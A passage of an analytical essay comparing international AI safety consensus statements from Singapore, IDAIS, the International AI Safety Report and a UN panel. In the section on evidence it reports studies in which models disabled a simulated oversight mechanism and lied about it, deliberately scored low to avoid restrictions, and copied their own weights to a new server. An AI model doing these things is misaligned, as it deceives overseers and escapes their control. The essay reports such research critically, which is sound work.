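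Both editions also include a diagram from *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. The diagram shows AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The contributors use it to introduce research on systems that lack one of the three, but they leave out the essay's conclusion.

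The agendas do cover research that a pause would depend on. The 2026 contributors want hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping their commitments without revealing secrets. Supporters of a pause can see this hardware as the first step towards one, while opponents can value it for checking much milder agreements.

### Priorities that nobody ranked

The most damaging sentence for the defence is in the 2026 conclusion: "Not all contributors agree on how to best prioritize the research objectives outlined here." Yet the document's title refers to priorities, and the organisers had wanted them too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the Singapore Conference on AI's web page about the 2025 edition, describes the need for research areas that are "prioritised" and that people broadly agree are valuable. An agenda passes the opposite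 test only if it sets an order of priorities that someone could dispute, and the contributors haven't agreed on one.

The summary for policymakers in the 2026 edition lists more than thirty research directions as priorities, across seven policy areas ranging from cyberattacks to mental health. The contributors rank neither the areas nor the directions within them, so a government that can afford only five projects can't tell from the summary which five to choose.

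The contributors also wrote in the executive summary that they were encouraged by "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities". That is hard to reconcile with the conclusion unless "priority" can mean either a topic that deserves more money or one that deserves money before the others. The contributors seem to agree on many priorities in the first sense and fewer in the second. This ambiguity makes their agreement look larger than it is.

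To their credit, the contributors did set some priorities. They gave society's resilience its own section and called three research needs critical: preventing misuse, making open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) safer, and evaluating and controlling systems that resist oversight. They also admitted their disagreement in print, whereas the geneticists in Miller's example hid theirs. The admission would be more useful if the contributors had explained which objectives they disagreed about and whether their disagreement was related to nationality.

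### Why rivals can share some of the work

The simplest reply to the objection is that a research agenda need not settle policy, just as a plan for cancer research need not set hospital budgets. Officials who helped run the 2025 conference made a modest version of this case in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, which describes the agenda as a research roadmap and a common language for countries that want to work together.

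This reply applies to the agendas themselves, but an agreed list of research topics is weak evidence for two claims people have made about them. Tegmark told Davies that the Paris summit had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that the Singapore government had been clever to say there was agreement. Xue Lan, the Tsinghua dean who also helped plan the conference, saw a sign of "a shared commitment to shaping a safer AI future".

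The contributors also explained why rivals would agree on research in particular. In 2025 they defined areas of mutual interest as research and information that developers would see as in their own interest to share widely. Their main source, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), separates two kinds of cooperation. Coordination means recognising shared views or pursuing the same goals independently. Collaboration means doing the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they jointly tested an OpenAI model. By this definition the Singapore agendas are coordination, which requires much less of the parties. For example, an American and a Chinese laboratory can both decide to study deception without giving each other access.

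Collaboration is harder because it can help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help one country catch up with another, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Rivals have managed such dangers before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

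They then assess four areas of AI safety and find two of them easier for rivals to cooperate on. The first is verification, which means checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This usually doesn't improve anybody's AI, and the parties can limit what inspectors see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The second is writing shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which mostly involves writing down what all the parties already know.

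Shared infrastructure and evaluations are more difficult. A partner could use a joint computing cluster to build dangerous systems. To find the worst a model can do, testers need techniques for drawing out its full abilities, and these techniques can also make a model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step" is one such technique, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. Tests of hacking ability may also require the partners to share sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperation in these areas, and they think some of it is fairly safe, such as work on tests for false or biased content.

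The Singapore contributors stretch this conclusion a little. In both editions they cite the paper for verification, risk-management standards and "risk evaluations", even though evaluations are in the more difficult half. In 2025 they warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The 2026 section on testing for dangerous capabilities has no such warning, but the contributors make a general exception elsewhere for sensitive intellectual property.

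The paper isn't independent support for the agendas either, because Bengio, Sören Mindermann and several of its other authors also contributed to the Singapore texts. None of the 22 authors lists an affiliation in China, so it is a Western account of what China might be willing to share. Chinese contributors later accepted the idea when they joined the agendas, which is some evidence that it isn't only a Western view.

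Mutual interest reasonably explains the general wording, since people who work for rivals have good reason to stop before the details become sensitive. But it can't explain why the contributors gave no probability of losing control of AI, because naming one wouldn't reveal a military secret.

### What changed in a year

The second edition is more specific than the first in several places, which suggests that a consensus rule does not reduce every text to platitudes.

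| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese contributors' employers | Universities and research institutes | Also Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT |
| Odds of losing control | No estimate; experts disagree | No estimate; a predictive pursuit |
| Open-weight models | Tampering can undo their safeguards | Also 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models |
| AI-enabled biological attack | A capability to test for | Possible within months or years |
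| Race between countries | Companies and nations often compete | Race framing is in no population's interest |
| Disagreement over priorities | Not mentioned | Admitted in the conclusion |

The claims about open-weight models are the best evidence that the agreement goes beyond platitudes. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, make many of the leading open-weight models. Yet the 2026 edition, which lists an Alibaba employee among its contributors, links such models to many incidents of misuse and warns that users can tamper with them. The contributors also credit open weights with spreading power and helping researchers.

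The warning that biological attacks "may be possible within months or years" is weaker than it looks, because it would be true whether an attack happened next spring or in 2034. The contributors were more definite about hacking. They reported that scientists broadly expected capabilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to spread and disrupt cybersecurity "within months". Readers can check that forecast, and people could reasonably have disagreed with it when it was published.

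The contributors also wrote in 2026 that "framing progress in AI as an adversarial race between global powers" serves no nation's population. This easily passes the opposite test, because in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. The contributors hedged their next sentence, writing that racing "may" be against everyone's interests if it involves cutting corners, but their first sentence was a position on a disputed question. It also came close to the subject of a pause without requiring anyone to slow down.

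The second edition is in some ways blander on the control of very powerful systems. The 2025 heading "AGI and ASI control problem" (ASI means superintelligence) became "Controlling and evaluating highly capable AI systems". The main agenda no longer has separate entries on off-switches, containment or corrigibility, which means letting authorised people shut a system down or change its goals. A companion report on AI agents has a chapter on interrupting them, so the subject hasn't disappeared entirely. The 2025 section on loss of control also quoted a well-known statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but the 2026 section doesn't.

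Another missing topic is how to stop outsiders from copying a closed model by training their own model on its answers. Someone may have objected to it, since American companies have accused Chinese ones of such copying, and staff of several Chinese companies joined the list in the year the topic was dropped. The writers may instead have been making room, because they also dropped the entries on model editing and explainability, which are not disputes between China and the West.

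## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: smaller groups, more specific demands

The IDAIS signatories asked a great deal of governments and companies, whereas the Singapore contributors asked little because they had ruled policy out of scope. Only 19 to 32 signatories attended each of the first four IDAIS meetings, so a contested sentence was more likely to survive than in a group of a hundred. Several of their demands would cost companies money or delay a product, so the signatories probably agreed to them deliberately.

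### Oxford and Beijing: a third of the budget and five red lines

The 19 Oxford signatories addressed most of their requests to governments. They wanted governments to monitor large data centres and to extend mandatory registration to open-source copies of powerful models. Developers would also have to tell the authorities in advance how they expected their systems to behave in outside tests and after release. This last request is a good idea because wrong predictions would show that a developer doesn't understand its own system.

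Their one firm number was the share of AI research and development budgets, at least a third, that they called on leading developers to spend on safety. They also called on governments to fund academic and non-profit work "in at least the same proportion". But they set no deadline or penalty, and they counted protection against "rare failure modes" as safety, so a company could probably relabel a good deal of its ordinary reliability work as safety work.

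The Oxford signatories also called for red lines without drawing any. The Beijing group drew five of them in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help
- take actions to "unduly" increase its power and influence
- "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons
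- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm"
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

"Unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are vague in the strict sense. The line on copying and improvement is much more precise. Taken literally, it requires both human approval and human assistance, so a company that approved a fully automated research programme and then left the AI to improve itself would still violate it. Many people at frontier companies hope to automate AI research, and they could not sign that sentence if they read it literally.

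The Beijing signatories also proposed that countries lose access to global markets unless an international audit found that their AI rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems would not cross the lines. The signatories repeated the demand for a third of research budgets, and this time they included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, whose companies would have had to spend the money.

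Two months later, many of the same people took similar positions in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Tsinghua dean Xue Lan and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner at the University of Toronto. They warned that if autonomous systems come to pursue undesirable goals, "we may be unable to keep them in check", as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. Until regulation is in place, they wanted major companies to make "if-then commitments", which state in advance what a company will do if its systems turn out to have a particular dangerous capability. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities. That is closer to a pause than anything in the Oxford or Beijing statements, though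 a halt would still depend on what a system is found to be capable of, and the article gives no odds of losing control either.

### Venice: proof before release

In Venice in September 2024, the scientists set out what developers should have to prove. Under their proposal, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), regulators would set early-warning thresholds, at which a model's abilities suggest that it may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories wanted safety cases because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model".

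States would also require audits before release, and the auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records. For models above the thresholds, states could demand that independent experts accept the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. This would be a binding evaluation, and it could stop work on a model halfway through. But the signatories wrote that states "should mandate" the audits and only that they "could require" the approval, the demand that would restrict developers most.

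The third part of the Venice plan was research on verification, so that states could check the claims of developers and perhaps, later, of other states. The methods would include independent audits, record-keeping software, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, neither the American nor the Chinese government could tell whether the other country's companies had declared their largest training runs.

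Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called this "the most substantive consensus so far". The Berggruen Institute, which publishes Noema, hosted the meeting, so the verdict is not neutral, but it seems right about safety guarantees. The Venice statement is vaguer about money than its predecessors. It replaces the earlier demand for a third of research budgets with a call for new funds for independent research, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development.

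### Shanghai: evidence about present systems

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. According to IDAIS, the signatories wrote that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The word "propensity" makes this a bold claim, because it means that the systems tend to do this, not just that they can. A researcher who thinks the experiments were contrived would have good reason not to sign.

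Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that much of the Shanghai statement "echoes previous IDAIS statements", but that the earlier ones placed the risks largely in the future. Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so the newsletter is unlikely to be hostile to it. The Shanghai statement still treated loss of control as a future risk. In the Chinese press, Gu (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, reported the argument as an inference that systems more intelligent than people may one day escape control, because existing systems have deceived their developers. Researchers dispute how far this evidence about existing systems applies to future ones.

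The Shanghai statement's demands were milder than its diagnosis. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025), which describes them in most detail, the signatories wanted developers to test their models thoroughly before release, with outside assessors taking part. If a model reached a critical threshold, such as being able to help non-experts make biochemical weapons, the developer should disclose the risk to the government. The Oxford statement went much further, requiring the developer to satisfy the regulator rather than just inform it. The Shanghai signatories also called for global red lines that outsiders can verify, which suggests that the five red lines published by the Beijing group sixteen months earlier had not settled the matter.

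### London: more legal force, a narrower threat

The London signatories of April 2026 made the most specific forecast in the series, that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. Readers can check the forecast in April 2027, but it will be hard to score because the signatories didn't say which capabilities they meant.

Their main demand was that governments and developers agree on thresholds for cyberattack capabilities, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A model that reached a threshold would be tested before release and delayed if necessary. During the delay, developers would give vetted defenders early access so that they could repair the flaws the model finds. The signatories thought delay especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of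 people have downloaded. Chinese scientists therefore signed a demand that would fall heavily on Chinese developers, who make many of those models.

In biology, the signatories wanted developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models' training data. They wanted authorities to examine risky systems early, under graded rules like those for laboratories that handle pathogens. They also called for comprehensive, mandatory screening of DNA orders "as an immediate priority".

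All this may have been a retreat to uncontroversial points rather than progress. The Chinese government had already agreed about the threat. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 initiative, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. No American government is likely to disagree with that. Loss of control, the whole subject of the Shanghai meeting, gets only a clause near the end of the London text, which doesn't mention red lines.

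The London signatories also asked for no limits on what the American or Chinese government might do with the models they considered dangerous in the hands of criminals, terrorists and lone individuals. The Beijing line on cyberattacks had applied to every AI system, including a government's own. The London signatories described systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, but did not consider whether such systems had reached the Beijing line or what should happen if they had.

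But people can agree about a threat and still disagree about the remedy. Many who fear terrorists with AI would oppose a law that delays releases, including the companies that would have to wait. The subject may also have been narrow because of how the organisers planned the meetings. They devoted this one to attacks that use AI, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) explains, and the previous one to deception. Several of the signatories had signed a call for a ban on superintelligence between the two meetings, so they were evidently still worried about control. London is best described as stronger on duties than earlier statements but narrower in the dangers it covers. If governments did set up thresholds, tests and delays for hacking, they could later use the same arrangements for loss of control, which is more than the Beijing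 red lines have offered so far.

### The two tests applied

The table applies the opposite test and the five-part test to the main claims and demands. For the five-part test, "before release" counts as a deadline.

| Statement | Claim or demand | Would an informed researcher sign the opposite? | What the five-part test finds missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Developers spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Yes | Deadline, consequence |
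| Oxford | Developers satisfy regulators that systems won't cross red lines | Yes | A measurable threshold |
| Beijing | No self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Yes | Who checks, deadline |
| Beijing | No "undue" increase in a system's power | No | Nearly everything |
| Beijing | Market access depends on an international audit | Yes | The auditor, the standard, deadline |
| Venice | Experts approve a safety case before further training or release | Yes | Threshold value; states only "could" require it |
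| Shanghai | Some systems already tend to undermine their creators' control | Yes | Not a demand |
| London | Weak non-state actors gain some state-level capabilities within a year | Yes | Not a demand |
| London | Governments harden critical infrastructure | No | Threshold, deadline, consequence |
| London | Thresholds trigger tests and delayed release, with legal force | Yes | Threshold value, date for the compact |

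Eight of the ten demands pass the opposite test, a far better result than the Singapore agendas would get. The rows are a selection, and the surrounding sentences would do worse. None of the demands passes the five-part test in full. The Oxford demand on red lines, the Venice approval and the London compact come closest, but all three lack a number.

The signatories relied on thresholds in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London without giving a value for any of them, which is hard to excuse completely. The immaturity of current tests may excuse the lack of a figure for capability. But the Beijing group also wanted registration above a threshold of computing power, which is easy to count. The scientists could have adopted the figure in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or argued for another.

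The objection also holds for the odds of losing control, which the Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements do not estimate. It is partly right about enforcement. The Beijing and Venice signatories described penalties, and the Venice group wanted an international body to coordinate them, but they never named anyone with the power to shut a rich country out of a market. The London compact has no named parties and no body to supervise it.

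The London statement is specific, however, about delaying releases and about legal force. A scientist who thinks voluntary promises are enough could not honestly sign it.

### The English and the Chinese

The Chinese versions of the Oxford, Venice and London statements contain the same main demands as the English ones, and the wording of the London compact is just as legal in Chinese. In several places, though, one version is stronger than the other.

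| Statement | English | Chinese, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | AI "may pose an existential risk" | AI will pose an existential risk |
| Oxford | Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | Developers must prove, in order to obtain regulators' approval |
| Venice | Many experts believe advanced AI "will arrive imminently" | Many think it will arrive sooner than the coming decades |
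| London | "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid |
| London | "significant damage is likely in the coming year" | Major damage may occur in the coming year |
| London | "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives |

The Chinese version of the Oxford statement is stronger than the English, and clearer on binding tests because it explicitly mentions approval. The Chinese version of the Venice statement is slightly weaker about timing, and that of the London statement is stronger in some places and weaker in others. The Chinese versions are therefore not consistently weaker, as one might expect if the drafters had softened them for the authorities in Beijing.

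The figures at the end of the London statement differ between the Chinese and English versions. The money at stake is about ten times larger in one version, and the number of lives is about ten times larger in the other. This is almost certainly a translation slip, since Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands and English by thousands. But if the signatories had negotiated the figures, somebody would probably have noticed. The figures are there for emphasis and aren't a joint estimate of anything. The difference between "may" and "will" in the Oxford statement calls for the same caution, since the drafters evidently didn't treat it as a point of principle.

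Tsinghua AIR's copy of the London statement defines "non-state actors" differently in English and Chinese, which could matter in practice. The English footnote includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI, while the Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders is arguably a non-state actor under the English definition, but it isn't one under the Chinese definition. Any government that uses such companies would care very much which definition went into a legal compact.

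### A specific text from a narrow group

A critic can accept most of this and still argue that the scientists could be specific because they had already chosen each other. The signatory lists that IDAIS published for the first four statements contain 106 signatures from only 58 people. Earlier signatories made up 11 of the 24 names in Beijing, 16 of 31 in Venice and 21 of 32 in Shanghai. Some increase is natural as the pool of past signatories grows, but many of the same people clearly keep signing. Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five statements, Zhang at least four (IDAIS's pages are inconsistent about whether he signed in Venice), and Hinton and Xue at least three each. Four of the Venice signatories worked for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues.

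The Science article doesn't show much wider Chinese participation than the IDAIS statements. Its four authors based in China were Yao, Zhang, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi, and all four have signed IDAIS statements.

Some absences are also informative. Nobody on the first four lists of signatories gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba or Huawei, though staff of all four contributed to the second Singapore agenda. A few guests may also have declined to sign the Oxford text because of its wording. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than 20 experts attended and that "some" of them signed, but a person can decline for other reasons, such as an employer's rules.

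The objection is valid against anyone who cites the London statement to show what Chinese and Western AI scientists in general believe. But it conflicts with the charge of vagueness, because if these people already thought alike, they didn't need vague wording to agree. Larger and more varied groups also don't always produce vaguer statements. The Beijing group was larger than the Oxford one and brought in executives of two Chinese AI developers, yet its red lines were more specific.

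Defenders of the dialogues also argue that a few well-placed people can matter more than a representative sample. Some of the regulars do advise governments. Bengio chairs the government-commissioned International AI Safety Report. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who signed three of the statements, sat on a United Nations advisory body on AI. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the think tank CAICT, which Concordia AI describes as important in safety evaluation, policy advice and standard-setting. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how prominent Chinese experts set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. A Chinese official has since confirmed that the association has government support, and Yao and Xue took part in its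 first big public session.

On the second day of the Beijing dialogue, the signatories also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo. The official account of that meeting records Chen's warm words about development and safety together, but not which risks they discussed. These meetings show that the scientists can put a specific demand to powerful people, which is useful, but officials who welcome a red line in private haven't promised anything, and their government may still decline to write it into law.

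## The International AI Safety Report: stating disagreement instead of leaving it out

Scientists who disagree about a question can also include the question and describe their disagreement. The International AI Safety Report, the survey of research that Bengio chairs, does this with loss of control. Readers should learn more from a good description of the disagreement than from a sentence that everyone could sign.

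### Why the writers can leave a dispute in

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, senior academics and a panel of government nominees then commented on a full draft, and the writers used the comments "where appropriate". The panel provided "technical feedback only". Nominees can argue against a passage but can't have it removed, so the writers don't need to describe a dispute vaguely to keep everyone's support.

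The drawback is that nobody has to agree with the result. According to the disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any contributor or any government. Being listed as a contributor therefore shows even less about a scientist's opinions than being on the Singapore list. The description of the writing process also includes no way for contributors to record dissent under their own names. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they didn't list the questions there. A year later, the contributors wrote more mildly that they "differ on some points" but share a belief in "constructive and transparent scientific discourse", which nobody would oppose.

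China nominated Zeng Yi to the 2025 panel, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce. The 2026 list includes China but not the United States. Xu (2026), writing in China Daily, also named China among the countries that had nominated or supported experts. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the government disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements, as it did elsewhere that winter. The report came out without American support, whereas under a consensus rule an American objection might have led to cuts in the text.

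American scientists and companies still took part in large numbers, but the Chinese contribution was smaller. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, but only one member of the writing team is listed with a China-based organisation. No major Chinese developer is among the 2026 reviewers, including Zhipu, which reviewed the 2025 edition.

### How the description of the dispute changed

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), published in May, called the likelihood of extreme control failures "highly contentious". It gave one of the sceptics' reasons, that researchers had made little progress towards the kind of system others fear. For the other side, it cited hypothetical scenarios and a statement about extinction signed by several hundred researchers, but noted that the statement didn't explicitly refer to loss of control. It also warned that expert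 opinion can guide people where research is scarce but can't replace research.

The January 2025 edition described three positions. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition describes only two. Some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, and others consider them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention". The 2026 edition is vaguer on this point, because the second group includes both researchers who expect humans to lose control and researchers who put the chance at 1%.

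The 2026 executive summary also omits the dispute. Its paragraph on loss of control says only that current systems lack the necessary capabilities but are improving. The paragraph on jobs, by contrast, begins its account of the future by saying that economists disagree, and gives both opinions. A minister who reads only the summary will learn that experts disagree about employment, but not that they disagree about whether AI could escape human control.

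### Who disagrees, why, and how strongly

The main text of the 2026 edition is better, citing six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are implausible. But the sentences themselves include no names, and "some" gives no idea of how many experts hold each view. The text also doesn't report whether the split is related to nationality, so readers can't tell from it whether Chinese and Western scientists disagree with each other.

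According to the International AI Safety Report, some sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces the dispute to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where people will deploy them. Separating these questions helps readers see what evidence should change whose mind. The Oxford phrase "a serious risk" is too vague for that. An experiment in which a model evades its monitors, for example, should worry a sceptic who relies on monitoring, but need not worry one who thinks AI will never be capable enough.

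The International AI Safety Report is weakest at showing how strongly people disagree. Its writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, but the section on loss of control contains no probabilities. The report lists the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. That is a fair reason not to give its own estimate, but it could still have reported the range of other people's estimates, since a range doesn't require anyone to agree on a number.

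"Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" fails the opposite test, because no informed researcher would sign a statement that experts agree. A recorded disagreement can therefore, by itself, be as easy to accept as a platitude, but it at least lets readers know why there is a gap. When the Singapore contributors left out the odds of losing control in 2026, readers couldn't tell whether the contributors had disagreed or run out of space. How much more readers learn from a recorded disagreement depends on the reasons given for it.

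### The evidence on both sides

The 2026 report cites some evidence for those reasons. In one laboratory study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) to a new server.

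On the other side, the report notes that these behaviours were rudimentary and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, and agents lost track of long tasks. To escape control, a system would have to combine several such abilities over a long period outside the laboratory, which the report judged to be beyond the systems of late 2025. It also says that the length of task an agent can manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so this argument was bound to weaken.

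The International AI Safety Report concludes that there is "still insufficient evidence" to tell whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a real risk of losing control. People who doubt the risk and people who worry about it can both accept that sentence. But the report first explains what the experiments found and why people interpret them differently, which none of the IDAIS statements had room to do.

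### Evaluations and the evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report is frank about the weakness of current tests. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results before release don't reliably predict its usefulness or risks afterwards. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. For loss of control, the report says it is hard to know at what threshold a model would be dangerous enough "to warrant mandatory mitigation". Even if everyone agreed on thresholds, capabilities might interact in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed one. These difficulties explain the missing numbers in the IDAIS statements better than anything in the statements themselves.

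However, the writers don't say whether evaluations should be binding, because they have a rule against recommending policies. They report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most such measures are voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law. The remedies they list for loss of control are technical, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and using some AI systems to oversee others, and don't include a pause. They do list "pacing AI deployment" among proposals to protect workers, so they could evidently mention a proposal to slow AI without endorsing it.

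The International AI Safety Report describes what it calls the evidence dilemma instead of making recommendations. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. This is true, but it doesn't help a government judge which mistake is worse.

Suppose a safety law would cost $10 billion a year. If a suspected danger is real, there is a 2% chance that it will cause $1 trillion of damage in the coming year, which the law would prevent. Suppose also that a year of research would settle whether the danger is real. Waiting saves $10 billion and exposes society to an expected loss of $20 billion multiplied by the chance p that the danger is real. So a government should wait if

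p × $20 billion < $10 billion

or in other words if p is below 50%. An expert who puts p at 10% should advise waiting, and one who puts it at 90% should advise acting now. Both can endorse the evidence dilemma wholeheartedly. It is a good description of the problem, but agreement on it is thin agreement.

### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in 2025 and asked it to document both consensus and disagreements. Its 40 members include two from China and two from the United States, and Bengio co-chairs it. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the text represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. On loss of control, the panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency, without mentioning the experts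 who find the scenario implausible. The panel had newer evidence than was available for the Safety Report, and expected agents soon to complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. But some experts would still have been sceptical after the five months between the two reports, however much agents had improved. The panel more likely left them out for lack of space, since it covered everything from farming to child safety in about sixty pages.

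The panel also adopted the evidence dilemma. It warns in its executive summary that by the time the evidence exists, "it might be too late", but omits the opposite danger of entrenching bad policies. This makes the dilemma sound more like an argument for acting early.

The panel's treatment of economics shows how to record a disagreement properly. It gives low, middle and extreme forecasts of AI's effect on growth, followed by the results of a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters. The median forecast was for American productivity to grow by about 1.2% a year by 2030, or just under 2% if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement was among people who assumed the same rate of AI progress, so they disagreed mainly about how the economy would respond. A similar account of what different experts expect on loss of control, and why they disagree,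 would be far more informative than the phrase "varies greatly".

Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's wish to be neutral has caused problems elsewhere. Salvaggio objects that the panel's consensus definition of AI doesn't mention the people who develop and train the models, although the panel itself blames most harm from AI-driven persuasion on design and deployment decisions.

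### Agreeing on how to find out

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that summarising evidence and forming a consensus are different jobs. He is a Stanford researcher who helped to write both full editions of the Safety Report, and he calls it the best summary available but thinks it should only summarise. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, lead the work of forming a consensus. NeurIPS would set up a standing working group, hold debates on disputed questions, and survey researchers before and after the event.

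Unlike the joint statements, the surveys would show how common the worry is among people who hadn't gone to a meeting about it. The sample would still be imperfect. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies and that visa problems keep some researchers away, though he hopes online participation would help them take part.

His two test cases are evaluations and thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to run evaluations "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers haven't agreed on which evaluations qualify. If they did, this vague legal phrase would gain a definite meaning, much as "freedom of speech" did in the courts. Researchers also disagree about using computing power as a threshold. Some think it works if regulators do it well, some consider it a poor measure of risk, and others would use it only alongside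 a more direct measure of risk.

Bommasani argues that people can agree on procedures for reducing their uncertainty, in response to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for any of this. In his example, experts disagree about how much danger open-weight models add, but broadly agree that the right thing to measure is the danger beyond what people could cause without them.

An agreement of this kind can have a lot of content. Suppose one researcher puts the chance that a planned type of AI system would escape control at 0.1%, and another puts it at 50%. Without accepting each other's estimates, they agree in advance that a certain test result is ten times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't, and that they will revise their estimates accordingly. Each such result then multiplies the odds by ten. After three independent results, the sceptic has moved from 0.1% to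 50%, and the other researcher from 50% to 99.9%. If three independent results each counted ten to one against the danger, the worried researcher would instead fall from 50% to 0.1%, where the sceptic started.

It is hard to agree on the "ten times". Someone who thinks the laboratory experiments are contrived might say that a bad result is only 1.1 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Three bad results would then move the sceptic from 0.1% to just 0.13%. Models that recognise tests make agreement harder, because a good result may only mean that the model detected the test. Bommasani chose topics on which technical expertise counts for most, and avoided broader questions such as whether governments should regulate AI now. He also accepts a criticism of the UN's climate panel, that seeking consensus can obscure extreme possibilities, and notes that AI experts disagree most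 about extreme risks.

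## Whether the same words mean the same thing in China and the West

Two researchers can agree on how to test for loss of control only if they mean the same thing by the term. A Chinese and an American scientist could both sign a sentence about "AI safety" with different dangers in mind. That would be harder to notice than vagueness, because each would find the sentence clear.

### One word for safety and security

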